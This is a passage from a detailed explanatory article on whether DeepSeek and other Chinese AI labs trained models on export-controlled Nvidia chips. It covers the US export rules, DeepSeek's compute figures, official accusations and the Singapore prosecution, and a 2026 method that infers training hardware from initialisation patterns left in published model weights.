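# DeepSeek and the question of whether Chinese AI labs used smuggled Nvidia chips

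## The export rules and what DeepSeek said it used, 2022 to January 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. Few people outside the field had heard of it until it released two large language models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged them in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) to be broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on about two thousand chips for less than $6 million. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion in market value.

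American executives and officials soon questioned DeepSeek's account, suspecting that it had obtained restricted chips. The first widely repeated claim was that it had 50,000 hidden H100s. The United States has required a licence for sales of the strongest AI chips to China since October 2022, but whether a given sale broke the rules depends a good deal on its date. For example, a Chinese company could legally buy one of Nvidia's best chips in the summer of 2023, but sales of the same chip were no longer legal that winter.

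### The two limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. News of limits on Nvidia's top chips had come out on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, but the October rule set out the restrictions in full. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), added an entry for advanced chips to the list of controlled goods. From 21 October a seller needed a licence to send any chip in that entry to China, and BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial, which in practice amounted to a ban.

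The entry covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once. The first was for processing power. A chip reached it if the number of operations it could do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. The second limit was for the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, 600 gigabytes per second counting both directions. Link speed matters because thousands of chips share the work of training a large model and constantly pass intermediate results to one another. With slow links, they spend much of their time waiting.

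The H100, then Nvidia's newest chip, was far over both limits. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros, which exporters must ignore under the rule. Without the shortcut, the figure is about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives roughly 15,800, more than three times the computing limit. The chip's links run at 900 gigabytes per second.

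The rules covered only chips that reached both the processing-power and link-speed limits, so Nvidia could make a legal product by slowing the links and leaving the processing power alone. Government sources told CSIS that they had expected Chinese customers to make do with the V100, a chip from 2017, and had thought a new design for China would take Nvidia several years. They did not know that Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips, normally to switch off parts with manufacturing defects. Nvidia blew fuses on the A100, the leading chip before the H100, to reduce its link speed, and had a legal version, the A800, almost at once. The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, took minor re-engineering. Its links run at 400 gigabytes per second.

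Both sold in very large numbers. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023, though this includes chips that few customers used for AI. CSIS also cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling in those months because the legal chips were nearly as good.

### The correction of October 2023

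Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dropped link speed as a test and generally took effect on 17 November 2023. A chip with processing power of 4,800 or more was now controlled whatever its link speed, and the H800 was well above that threshold. For weaker chips, BIS added a measure called performance density, which is processing power relative to the area of the chip. BIS's reason, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was that some chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

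The new rule also extended the licence requirement to many more countries. Its presumption of approval did not apply to any buyer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere.

Nvidia answered with the H20, a chip from the same Hopper generation as the H100 but with much less processing power. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes it as the latest in a series of chips that Nvidia modified in response to the controls. The H20 has itself needed an export licence since April 2025.

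| Chip | What it is | When Nvidia could legally sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100 | Freely until autumn 2022 |
| H100 | The full-strength Hopper chip | Never freely |
| H800 | An H100 with slower links, made for China | Freely until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | A weaker Hopper chip, made for China after the H800 | Freely until April 2025, since then with a licence |
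| Blackwell (B200, B300, GB200, GB300) | The generation after Hopper | Never without a licence |

### High-Flyer's A100s

Liang was buying Nvidia chips long before he had an AI company. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded in 2015 that uses machine learning to trade. CSIS treats High-Flyer as the parent company, while other accounts call the two sister firms. In a 2023 interview, Liang said the fund went from one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip at issue here) to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. The Financial Times, cited by CSIS, reported that by mid-2022 the fund had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres. Only four other companies in China, all big technology firms, had that many A100s.

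High-Flyer acquired its A100s before the first export rule of October 2022. The rule governs sales and shipments, so the fund could keep using the chips it had, even though Nvidia could no longer send it more. Liang has been open about the difficulty of getting newer chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes his remark that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

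### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek set out its account of V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight chips each. It measured the work in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
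| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.576 million that became famous as the price of DeepSeek's success is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's official training run. It assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so it is not what the cluster cost to buy. DeepSeek itself noted that the figure covers only that run and excludes earlier research and test runs. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the output of an R1-series model, which has no line in the table. In *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Greg Allen spoke of hundreds of experiments behind the final run and added that the figure leaves out the computing needed to serve users. The figure therefore can't be usefully compared with an American company's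 whole AI budget.

DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) in January 2025 without a training cost, and supplied one in September in the supplement to the Nature version. R1 starts from V3's base model and adds reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same 512 for about 80 hours. With 5,000 GPU-hours for preparing data, the total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that this comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model.

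In the supplement, DeepSeek also disclosed that it had prepared for R1 by experimenting with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model on A100s. Reuters called this the company's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s, in a story that CTV News carried as *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The acknowledgement was unsurprising given High-Flyer's purchases. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s had arrived before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

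### Do the numbers add up?

The 2.788 million GPU-hours reported for V3, divided among 2,048 chips, come to 1,361 hours each, or about 57 days. That fits DeepSeek's statement that pre-training alone took less than two months.

Next comes the amount of computation. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter for every token of training text, two for running the model forward and four for working out how to correct it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a fraction of the network at a time, in this case 37 billion parameters per token. So:

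6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training in 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 10 billion chip-seconds, required each chip to average about 330 trillion useful operations per second.

An H800 could perform the required 330 trillion operations per second, which is about a third of its 16-bit peak. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper by Zhao, Deng and other DeepSeek engineers, reports that each chip performed between 385 and 432 trillion operations per second during V3's training, depending on how part of the work is counted. It gives these rates as 39 to 44 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak, which implies a peak of about 989 trillion, the same as the H100's. DeepSeek also did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the peak, and the requirement is only a sixth of that 8-bit peak.

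The rule of thumb gives a lower rate than the engineers measured because it leaves out some of the computation, chiefly the part that relates each token to the others around it. Zhao and colleagues put the total at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. Using their figure and only the pre-training hours, the rate is about 386 trillion operations per second per GPU, almost exactly what they measured. They also reported a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the time calculated from the pre-training GPU-hours.

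All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows mainly that the company's account is internally consistent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a partly independent check. It uses general formulas for training compute to estimate that a model of V3's kind would need 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, against the 2.8 million reported. A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also supports the reported figure. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many as V3, mostly because it uses all of its parameters for every token and needs nearly ten times as many operations for each.

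So the account is possible, and even unremarkable, but this is a weak test. Outsiders can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to rely on the company's own figures for the amount of text and the number of hours. Even if DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text as it reported, the required rate would still be well below the peak. And since the H800 and the H100 have the same peak, the calculation can't show which chip DeepSeek used.

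V3's engineering offers better evidence on that point. DeepSeek worked hard to get around slow links. It avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of the model across chips and needs very fast connections. It also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved part of every chip to manage traffic. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this. The analyst Ben Thompson made this argument early on, and CSIS accepts it as strong evidence that DeepSeek uses many H800s and that H800s alone could have produced V3.

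CSIS rightly does not accept DeepSeek's account as proof that it had no other chips. A company that admitted to training on H100s in China would be confessing to a breach of US law, so DeepSeek's silence about them is weak evidence that it had none. The 2,048 chips also cover only one training run, and DeepSeek needs chips for experiments and for answering users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes it running V3 and R1 on H800s in groups of 32 for reading prompts and 144 for writing answers. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their training network could in theory have held 16,384 chips and that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand. This describes one network, and the company's total stock could be larger.

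### Four questions in one

Much of the argument about DeepSeek runs together four questions that can have different answers:

- Which chips did the company use?
- Was it legal to sell them to the buyer at the time?
- Were they in China, or in a data centre abroad?
- Which model did they train, if any?

High-Flyer's A100s are in China, and DeepSeek used them in preparing R1. Nvidia may no longer freely sell A100s to China, but these are legal because the fund bought them before the restrictions took effect. Shipping H800s to China was ordinary trade in early 2023 but would have been smuggling in early 2024. A Chinese company that rents H100s in another country and uses them over the network has brought no chip into China, so evidence that it trained a model on H100s would not by itself show that anyone had smuggled them.

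## The claim of 50,000 hidden H100s and the official inquiries, 2025

The best-known accusation against DeepSeek came on 23 January 2025, three days after it released R1, when Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, spoke to CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he said, without giving a source, and added that the company could not talk about them because of the export controls. Wang's company sold training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, and he described the contest with China as an "AI war", according to Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025), a copy of CNBC's article.

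Elon Musk, who runs the DeepSeek competitor xAI, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview but added no evidence, as McKenna (2025) reported in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. Wang's longer answer, which Zafar quoted in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*, was about Chinese labs in general. He thought they had more H100s than people realised but expected the controls to limit them from then on.

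Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, another American competitor, at first repeated Wang's figure in interviews, then corrected himself in a footnote to his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He explained that the reporting had been about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, and that he had assumed they were H100s because the H100 is by far the best-known Hopper chip. The Hopper generation also includes the H800 and the H20.

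Wang may have made the same mistake. Amodei credited the 50,000 figure to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. The firm's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), published on 31 January, put DeepSeek's access at around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". That was eight days after Wang's interview, so he would have had to rely on an earlier remark by the firm or someone else's version of it. Because the number matches and Amodei made the same mistake, this is the most likely explanation for Wang's claim, but it remains a guess.

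### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis's estimate covers four kinds of chip. Three of them were legal to sell to China at some point.

| Chip | Estimated number | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | High-Flyer bought them before any controls existed |
| H800 | 10,000 | Nvidia could sell them to China freely until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 30,000 | Nvidia could sell them to China freely until April 2025 |
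| H100 | 10,000 | Nvidia could never sell them to China freely |

The three Hopper types add up to 50,000, and the A100s bring the total to 60,000. Both totals appear in later accusations.

The A100s raise no question of smuggling because, according to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer bought them in 2021. The H800s were lawful if they arrived before the 2023 rule took effect, as Nvidia says they did. The H20 was still on open sale in January 2025, when SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had many more on order. The Trump administration did not tell Nvidia until 15 April that it would need a licence for the H20, according to Tech Policy Press's *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*.

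That leaves the 10,000 H100s, a fifth of the number Wang gave. Amodei drew the same distinctions, judging that a substantial part of DeepSeek's stock consisted of chips that the United States had never banned, chips that had shipped before a ban, and some that "seem very likely to have been smuggled". He wrote that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled.

This last step is slightly hasty because it assumes that the H100s were in China rather than rented abroad. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips, that it shared them with High-Flyer, and that they were spread across different places to some extent. But SemiAnalysis also believed that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, which makes it less likely that all 10,000 were rented.

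In the free part of its article, SemiAnalysis did not say where the H100s had come from or how it had arrived at the number. Its only explanation for the size of DeepSeek's stock was "the lag in export controls". A lag could account for the H800s and H20s, but not the H100s, which the first export-control rule covered.

In its first public response, Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls, as Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*.

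### Washington looks to Singapore

Bloomberg soon reported that American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had got round the controls with the help of third parties in Singapore, according to The Star's *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025). Other accounts said the Commerce Department was investigating.

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee to run the Commerce Department, seemed to have made up his mind about DeepSeek already. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, he told senators that the company had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and "found their ways around it" (Bloomberg Law, *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that he dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that DeepSeek had done everything above board. His remarks are consistent with either smuggling or lawful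 purchases of H800s.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley placed more emphasis on legal purchases. In a letter to Lutnick that the Senate Banking Committee published in February, they called DeepSeek "an export control failure". They thought it had needed H800s "and possibly the more advanced H100", and they blamed the Commerce Department for giving in to corporate lobbying and leaving a loophole open too long. On their account, DeepSeek could have legally acquired most of the chips it needed.

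The suspicion of Singapore came largely from Nvidia's accounts. In January the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party pointed out that most shipments Nvidia booked to Singapore went to users elsewhere. They wanted strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless they cracked down on the trade. The committee's later figures show that China accounted for 25 per cent of Nvidia's sales in January 2022 and Singapore for less than 5 per cent. After the export controls took effect, China's share fell and Singapore's rose above it. Yet chips physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

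A gap like this is a reason to look more closely, but it can have an innocent cause. The same gap would appear if a multinational company paid for its chips through a Singapore office and installed them in another permitted country.

### The Singapore prosecution

On 26 February 2025 Singapore's police and customs officers raided more than 20 places and arrested nine people, Fortune (2025) reported. Prosecutors charged three of them the next day: Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun, both Singaporeans, and Li Ming, a Chinese national. According to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025), prosecutors accused Li of falsely telling a server supplier in 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would be the servers' end user. *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025), a Reuters story carried by The Star, reported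 that prosecutors gave the court that figure in March and named the American server makers Dell and Super Micro as the victims.

The link to DeepSeek came from the local broadcaster CNA, which said it "understands" that the cases concerned Nvidia chips moved from Singapore for DeepSeek's use but gave no details, according to an AFP report in The Sun. The authorities' account was much vaguer. Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* reports that they had acted on an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown destination. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*. Digital Watch's *Singapore expands charges in server fraud case* notes that officials had not confirmed that US export controls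 applied to the servers.

On 2 April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person in the case, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of a Singapore company called Aperia International. From November 2023 to February 2025, she allegedly conspired with Wei, its former chief executive, and Woon, its former head of sales, to tell Dell that Aperia would be the end user of servers it was buying. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), which does not mention DeepSeek.

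Three months later, on 6 July, prosecutors charged Wei with nine more offences, six of fraud and three of money laundering. They say he spent more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house. They also charged Aperia International and two related companies, and added Asus to the suppliers they say were deceived. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reported that Wei and the companies are contesting all the charges. As of July 2026, pre-trial conferences for Wei and the companies were due on 14 August.

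Convictions would establish that the defendants lied to server makers about who would use the machines. Linking DeepSeek to the case would still require evidence of where the servers went after Malaysia, and the published charges do not address that.

### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

The fullest official accusation of 2025 is *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published on 16 April. Its four main findings concern user data, censorship, chips and distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The committee had its own evidence on distillation, including a written statement from OpenAI, but offered nothing comparable on chips.

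The committee worded its findings on chips cautiously, writing that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" Nvidia's advanced chips and that it "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that are "currently restricted" from export to China. The estimate of at least 60,000 chips and their division into four types come from SemiAnalysis's article, so they don't corroborate it. The rest of the chip section draws on Nvidia's financial filings and on press reports, including a Wall Street Journal story about Chinese buyers obtaining Nvidia's newest chips.

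The word "currently" also matters because the export rules had changed. On the day the committee published, all four types of chip needed a licence, though the H20 had needed one for only a day. But 50,000 of the 60,000 chips were of types that Nvidia could once sell to China without a licence. A reader who doesn't know the dates could easily take the sentence to mean that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of smuggled chips.

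The committee misstated the charges in the Singapore case. It wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with "the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek", in violation of US export controls. They were charged with defrauding server suppliers, and the Reuters story it cited mentions fraud in the headline. When the committee described the same case in an April 2026 report on China's AI supply chain, it referred to servers going to China and did not mention DeepSeek.

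Along with the report, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, sent Nvidia a letter. They asked about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 chips since 2020, and wanted an answer by 30 April, according to Claims Journal (2025). They wrote only that DeepSeek's success "suggests that loopholes or indirect channels may still exist", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Faces House Panel Probe Over Alleged Supply To China's DeepSeek*.

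To address smuggling directly, the committee recommended more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, closer scrutiny of exports to places such as Singapore, and chips that can report their location. It also asked for controls on things that were legal, or had been until that week, including the H20 and similar chips and remote access to American chips in data centres.

### From "may have been" to "were"

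The committee grew more certain over the following days without producing new evidence. In its press release of 16 April, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), it said the 60,000 chips "may have been obtained in circumvention of U.S. export controls". The Democratic members used the same words in their version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

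Nine days later, the committee wrote in its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that its report had revealed that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through "shell companies and third-party vendors". The report contains no such finding. It describes in general terms how Chinese firms can buy through intermediary countries, but it identifies no shell company that bought chips for DeepSeek. The newsletter also lists A100s among the restricted chips that raise concerns about enforcement, although High-Flyer bought its A100s before they were restricted.

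Later documents present the stronger version as fact. In a July 2025 letter about the H20, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that its April report had "detailed" how H20s directly enabled the development of R1. That report lists H20s among DeepSeek's chips but does not connect them with R1's development. In its April 2026 report, the committee wrote that *DeepSeek Unmasked* had "revealed" that Chinese models benefited from training on restricted Nvidia chips. That citation again leads back to SemiAnalysis's estimate.

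Two days after the committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI) took a much more cautious view in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025). Its researchers wrote, "We have no technical evidence to indicate that DeepSeek circumvented export controls." They could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that its methods would give the reported efficiency on that hardware.

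This doesn't clear DeepSeek, since the same researchers thought technical evidence would be very hard to get. To test the company's account properly, someone would have to buy the same H800s, rebuild its low-level code and see whether training sped up as much as DeepSeek claimed. Even a good simulation would not be conclusive. NSDPI suggested looking at a company's power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

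### The State Department's allegation

In June 2025, a senior State Department official anonymously told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls". This was the first such accusation from inside the government since Lutnick took office. The official also accused the company of helping China's military and intelligence services. NDTV published the Reuters story as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

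The headline goes further than the official, who declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls and gave no details about the shell companies. The official also said that DeepSeek was trying to use American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres. Reuters noted that this was generally legal unless the Chinese company was on a US trade blacklist or the exporter knew that it was helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek was not on such a list, and in April 2026 the House committee was still proposing that BIS consider adding it.

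Three people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that DeepSeek had acquired H100s after the United States banned their sale to China, though far fewer than the 50,000 Wang had claimed. Reuters could not verify the number. SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 10,000 would fit this description, but so would a few hundred. These accounts are the best public evidence from 2025 that DeepSeek had any H100s, but the sources are anonymous, and Reuters did not report how the chips reached the company or what it used them for.

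DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips, but Nvidia replied, "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100." Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, and it can more easily vouch for the H800s it sold than rule out H100s that a middleman resold. Its statement was also about the chips DeepSeek used, so it could be true of V3 and R1 even if DeepSeek had H100s for other work.

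### What Nvidia's own records added

The House committee later obtained documents from Nvidia, which Moolenaar described in a letter to Lutnick on 28 January 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). According to Moolenaar, the records showed that Nvidia's engineers had given DeepSeek extensive technical support and helped it train much more efficiently. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a product for its business customers.

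Moolenaar complained that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of H800s, which weakened the effect of the export controls, and that the Chinese military later used DeepSeek's models. He did not say that Nvidia's help had been illegal, and he acknowledged that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian company at the time and had not been on any blacklist. He wanted Lutnick to strictly enforce a new rule on selling the H200, a stronger Hopper chip, to China.

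Moolenaar's letter quoted an internal Nvidia report as saying that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". That sentence appears word for word in DeepSeek's public technical report on V3, as does the phrase "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which Moolenaar used to describe Nvidia's help. Nvidia's staff had apparently copied both from the technical report, so the quotation does not give DeepSeek's account of which chips it used the strong support that a measurement by Nvidia's own engineers would have.

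## The Blackwell allegations and the traces in the models' weights, December 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025 the dispute turned to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The legal position was simpler than for the H800 or H20, because Nvidia has never been free to sell Blackwell chips to China. Any that got there without a licence did so in breach of US rules.

The first accusation came from The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, which cited unnamed sources who said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. Buyers first installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Companies that develop server equipment inspected the installations. Dealers then took the servers apart, got the hardware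 through customs under false pretences and reassembled it in China. The Decoder added that the smugglers preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to move and maintain.

China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) recounts that Nvidia told The Information it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched". Nvidia told Bloomberg much the same and said it followed up any report of smuggling. This was a weaker reply than its June 2025 response about H100s, when it said its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. If the chips left only after the inspectors had gone, Nvidia's not having seen evidence is also weak evidence that no smuggling took place. DeepSeek did not respond.

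### The official who pointed to Inner Mongolia

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official believed the chips were probably in a cluster at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, northern China, and that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that it had used American hardware before releasing the model. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

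It is unclear how much this adds to The Information's account, since both rely on anonymous sources and could draw on the same intelligence. The government also had to decide at the time whether DeepSeek could buy H200s. The official declined to tell Reuters how the news would affect that decision, according to the version of the story in the Deccan Herald.

Nvidia declined to comment this time, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. DeepSeek answered neither accusation when reporters asked, but it had also ignored Reuters' questions about H100s the year before, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

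DeepSeek has since planned another site in Inner Mongolia, which is easy to confuse with the alleged cluster. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a one-gigawatt project at Ulanqab that would use Huawei chips and could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, too late to have trained a model released in 2026.

### Running V4 on Huawei chips

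DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 in a smaller version called Flash and a larger one called Pro. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. According to eyeonchina's *Where Are They Now*, DeepSeek built V4 to run on Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 950 and processors from Cambricon. Before the release, DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks to adapt its software but withheld the model from Nvidia and AMD. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei responded to Reuters' request for comment for *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*.

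None of this conflicts with the Blackwell allegation. A finished model is a set of numbers, and Huawei's chips can run it regardless of which chips trained it. Huawei's engineers would also learn nothing about DeepSeek's original hardware by training V4's published weights further on Ascend chips. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, but the hardware table discussed below lists no such disclosure for V4.

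### How a chip leaves a mark

The first technical evidence came on 12 November 2026, when Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He worked only from the weights that the Chinese companies had published.

His method depends on initialisation, the step before training in which software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers. PyTorch, the most common software for this work, calculates them from a starting number called a seed, so that engineers can repeat an experiment exactly. The same seed on the same kind of chip always gives the same weights.

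The same seed may not produce the same starting weights on a different kind of chip. A GPU divides the work of filling in the weights among many parallel threads, each with its own sequence of random numbers. Suppose four threads take turns filling a long row of weights. Thread 1 fills weights 1, 5 and 9. On a chip that uses five threads, thread 1 fills weights 1, 6 and 11, and weight 5 gets the first number from thread 5 instead of the second number from thread 1. Most of the numbers land in different places, even though the sequences are the same.

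The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. For a large enough set of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core, as Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*.

| Chip | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (the SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

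Programmers knew about this kind of difference before DePue used it. In *Unreproducible pseudorandomness using CPU*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user could not reproduce results after switching to a different Nvidia card. The user was told that PyTorch does not guarantee the same random numbers on different GPUs.

Training then changes some weights much more than others. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the rows for tokens that never appear in the training text stay very close to their starting values. Most other weights move much further, but Owen quotes DePue as finding that they keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to where they began.

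### Searching for the seed

DePue did not know which seeds the companies had used, so he had a computer try about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout, generate the starting weights for each, and compare them with the published model. He then tested the best match, without further adjustment, on weights he had kept out of the search. A coincidental match should fail on those weights.

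He also ran the initialisation on real chips for two models, and *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) gives the results. On a B300, standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99 (1 is a perfect match), and 445 of those rows were identical in every bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

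### Which models match Blackwell

DePue found a Blackwell layout in six models from four companies. Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper.

| Company | Latest earlier model that matches Hopper | Models that match Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026): B200 or B300; V4-Pro (April 2026): GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026): GB200 or GB300 |
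| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026): B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026): GB200 or GB300 |

The six models may come from only five training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with more post-training.

Other Chinese companies do not seem to have made the change. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. He found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0 from Meituan, which says it trained the model on specialised AI chips. The missing pattern is consistent with Meituan's claim but doesn't prove it.

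Moonshot released another model, Kimi K2.7-Code, six weeks before K3. It built the model on weights from its Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300, and the company seems to have added that part on newer hardware. A model can therefore carry an old pattern long after its developer has moved to new chips. R1, for example, started from V3's base model and would have inherited V3's Hopper pattern whatever chips DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning.

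### Could the matches be wrong?

With 6 trillion tries, some combinations will fit quite well by luck. Statisticians measure such fits in sigma, the typical size of a random fluctuation, and the best of N purely random tries should reach about √(2 ln N). Here that gives:

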